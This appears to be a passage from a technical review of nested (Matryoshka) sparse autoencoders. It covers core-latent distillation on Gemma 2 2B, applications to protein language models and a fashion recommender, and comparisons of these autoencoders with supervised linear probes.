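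*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trains Matryoshka SAEs with 8,192 latents and TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70m. It also trains Matryoshka SAEs on the embedding layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and uses public SAEs for the other layers of those two models. The design of a large SAE release matters partly because many later studies inherit it.

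### Distilling a core of latents

Nesting orders a dictionary but does not make training reproducible. Two runs can put different latents in the first prefix, and some of those latents may be redundant or combine several concepts. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling look for a small set of early latents, called the core, that stay useful when they retrain the rest of the SAE. The core sits at the front of the dictionary and contributes to every prefix's reconstruction, though it has no error term of its own. They find it by repeating a cycle:

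1. Train a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the current core at the front.
2. Score each latent in the core and the first prefix by its estimated effect on the model's next-token loss.
3. Keep the fewest latents that account for 90% of the total score. These form the next core.
4. Copy their encoder directions into a new SAE and freeze them. Reset everything else, including the core's decoder directions and biases.

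The starting core came from a Matryoshka SAE in the *SAEBench* collection. The score uses a method called gradient times activation. For latent $j$ on token $u$ it is

$$\left|\,f_j(\mathbf{x}_u)\;\mathbf{g}_u \cdot \mathbf{d}_j\,\right|$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the decoder direction, scaled to length one, and $\mathbf{g}_u$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves in each direction. If a latent fires at 4, and moving one unit along its direction changes the loss by 0.01, the score is 0.04. This approximates the change in loss from switching the latent off. The latent's overall score is the 99th percentile across tokens. If five latents had overall scores of 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3, the first three would form the core, because they account for 92% of the total.

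Because the formula uses a percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, so the core can contain only fairly frequent latents. This would exclude a general but uncommon concept such as "mollusc".

After seven cycles at an L0 of 320, not counting the core, 197 latents, about 0.3% of the dictionary, were in both of the last two cores. This overlap does not show that independent runs would find the same latents, because the researchers copied the encoder directions from each cycle to the next. They also trained an SAE with a core of 197 random directions. It almost stopped using its core, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using it. A core of trained latents picked at random from the first prefix would have been a harder baseline to beat than random directions.

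How well the method works also depends on L0. At L0s of 20 to 80, few latents carried over from one cycle to the next, and at 640 training could collapse. Carry-over was highest at 160 and 320, but the advantages of Matryoshka SAEs on *SAEBench* mostly appear below 200.

Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs at L0s from 20 to 640 with the 197 encoder directions frozen. These SAEs produced the gains on absorption and RAVEL described earlier. Chanin's audit gives some reason to take the RAVEL gain seriously. RAVEL scores whether an edit changes the intended attribute and leaves the others alone, and this was one of the few scores that reliably separated his Matryoshka variants. A difference between two SAEs is reliable at about 0.004 on this score, compared with 0.075 on RAVEL's score for the intended change alone.

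Finding the core took seven training cycles, but each later SAE takes the same compute to train as an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. Only the direction a core latent detects is frozen. The latent's threshold and decoder direction can still change, so an interpretation from one SAE may not hold exactly in the next.

### Protein models

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied nested sparse autoencoders to ESM2, a family of language models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. They expected nesting to work well because proteins have structure at several scales, from short local patterns to large assemblies. The program ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the activations of the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM2.

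They compared nested SAEs with TopK SAEs, both with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 100, on 476 concepts that experts had annotated in the Swiss-Prot protein database. A latent matched a concept if it detected it with an F1 above 0.5:

| ESM2 version | SAE | Concepts with a match | Matching pairs of latent and concept | Pairs per matched concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Nested | 233 | 2,677 | 11.5 |
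| 3 billion parameters | TopK | 233 | 2,461 | 10.6 |
| 8 million parameters | Nested | 72 | 287 | 4.0 |
| 8 million parameters | TopK | 95 | 844 | 8.9 |

On the large model, the two designs found the same number of concepts. The nested SAE had 9% more matching pairs, but this is not clearly an advantage, since having many latents for one concept can be a sign of splitting. On the small model, the nested SAE found fewer concepts. The size of the protein model mattered far more than the design of the SAE. Parsan and colleagues did not measure absorption. They also did not vary the group sizes, and other sizes might have done better.

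Parsan and colleagues also used a nested SAE for steering, because they expected its early latents to represent broad concepts that would apply to many proteins. The first group had only about 20 latents, and they chose one that tracks how strongly amino acids repel water. Turning it down increased the water-exposed surface of myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein, by 31.5% in ESMFold's predicted structure. Three of four randomly chosen latents had no effect on the prediction, and the fourth had a small one. But turning the chosen latent up to the highest setting they tried also increased the exposed surface, by 16%, so strong edits in either direction may disturb the predicted shape. The experiment covered one protein and did not include a latent from a TopK SAE. They acknowledge that a supervised linear probe might achieve the same effect.

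### Shopping recommendations

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, worked with a much smaller system, which represents each shopper and product on Amazon Fashion by 20 numbers and predicts interest from the dot product of the two vectors. They trained two SAEs with 50 latents each on the product vectors, an ordinary one and a nested one with prefixes of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50.

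To compare the nested SAE with an ordinary one, the researchers replaced the product vectors with each SAE's reconstructions and measured the recommendations by AUC, the chance that the system ranks a product the shopper chose above one they did not. AUC was 0.775 with the nested SAE and 0.769 with the ordinary one, and the two top-ten lists overlapped by 87.5% on average for 20 shoppers. Nesting did not harm the recommendations, but a difference this small may be noise.

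The comparison does not show whether nesting improved monosemanticity, as it was supposed to. Alfasi and colleagues tuned both SAEs to maximise the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced for images, but they report the scores of individual latents only for the nested SAE. Those scores ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20, and the later latents tended to score highest. A language model gave the first 22 latents broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry". That label fits almost everything in a fashion catalogue, so these latents may be uninformative rather than usefully general.

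Six latents responded mainly to women's products, which made up 53% of the items recommended to 50 shoppers. That share rose to 54% when the researchers increased the latents' strength by half and fell to 52% when they halved it. Both changes are in the expected direction but too small to establish that the latents give useful control.

### Comparison with supervised probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with five kinds of probe trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression on raw activations, including when training examples were scarce, labels contained errors, or the test data differed from the training data.

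The most direct comparison of a nested SAE with probes uses artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on two million activations from their dataset to detect its 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, reached about 0.88. If precision and recall are equal for both, the SAE misses about 12 of every 100 occurrences of a feature, compared with fewer than 3 for the probes.

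Even the best SAE design scored substantially below the probes. The probes had the advantage of learning from labels, which the SAE doesn't use. But the scoring also favoured the SAE, because its F1 compares each latent with the feature it matches best, so a feature with no latent of its own need not lower the score.

The gap matters less if a classifier can combine several latents. In Chanin's audit on the same data, classifiers that used 16 latents identified single features with more than 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, whatever its design. These tests had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which made them easier than detecting a rare feature in ordinary data. Such a classifier also needs labels, so it loses the main advantage of an SAE over a probe.

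The evidence on language models is less direct. Martin-Linares and Ling, whose own method builds on Matryoshka SAEs, conclude from *SAEBench* that probes and small networks trained on raw activations often match or beat SAE latents when labels are available. A nested loss can fill gaps that absorption leaves in a general latent, but it still trains that latent to reconstruct activations, whereas a probe is trained only to detect one concept.

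SAEs have faced the same difficulty in steering. Chanin cites work in which steering with SAE latents did worse than both prompting the model and adding the difference between its average activations with and without a concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported negative results on a safety-related probing task before it released *Gemma Scope 2*. In the technical report, McDougall and colleagues ask other researchers to find practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines, and say they are less excited about research into new SAE designs.
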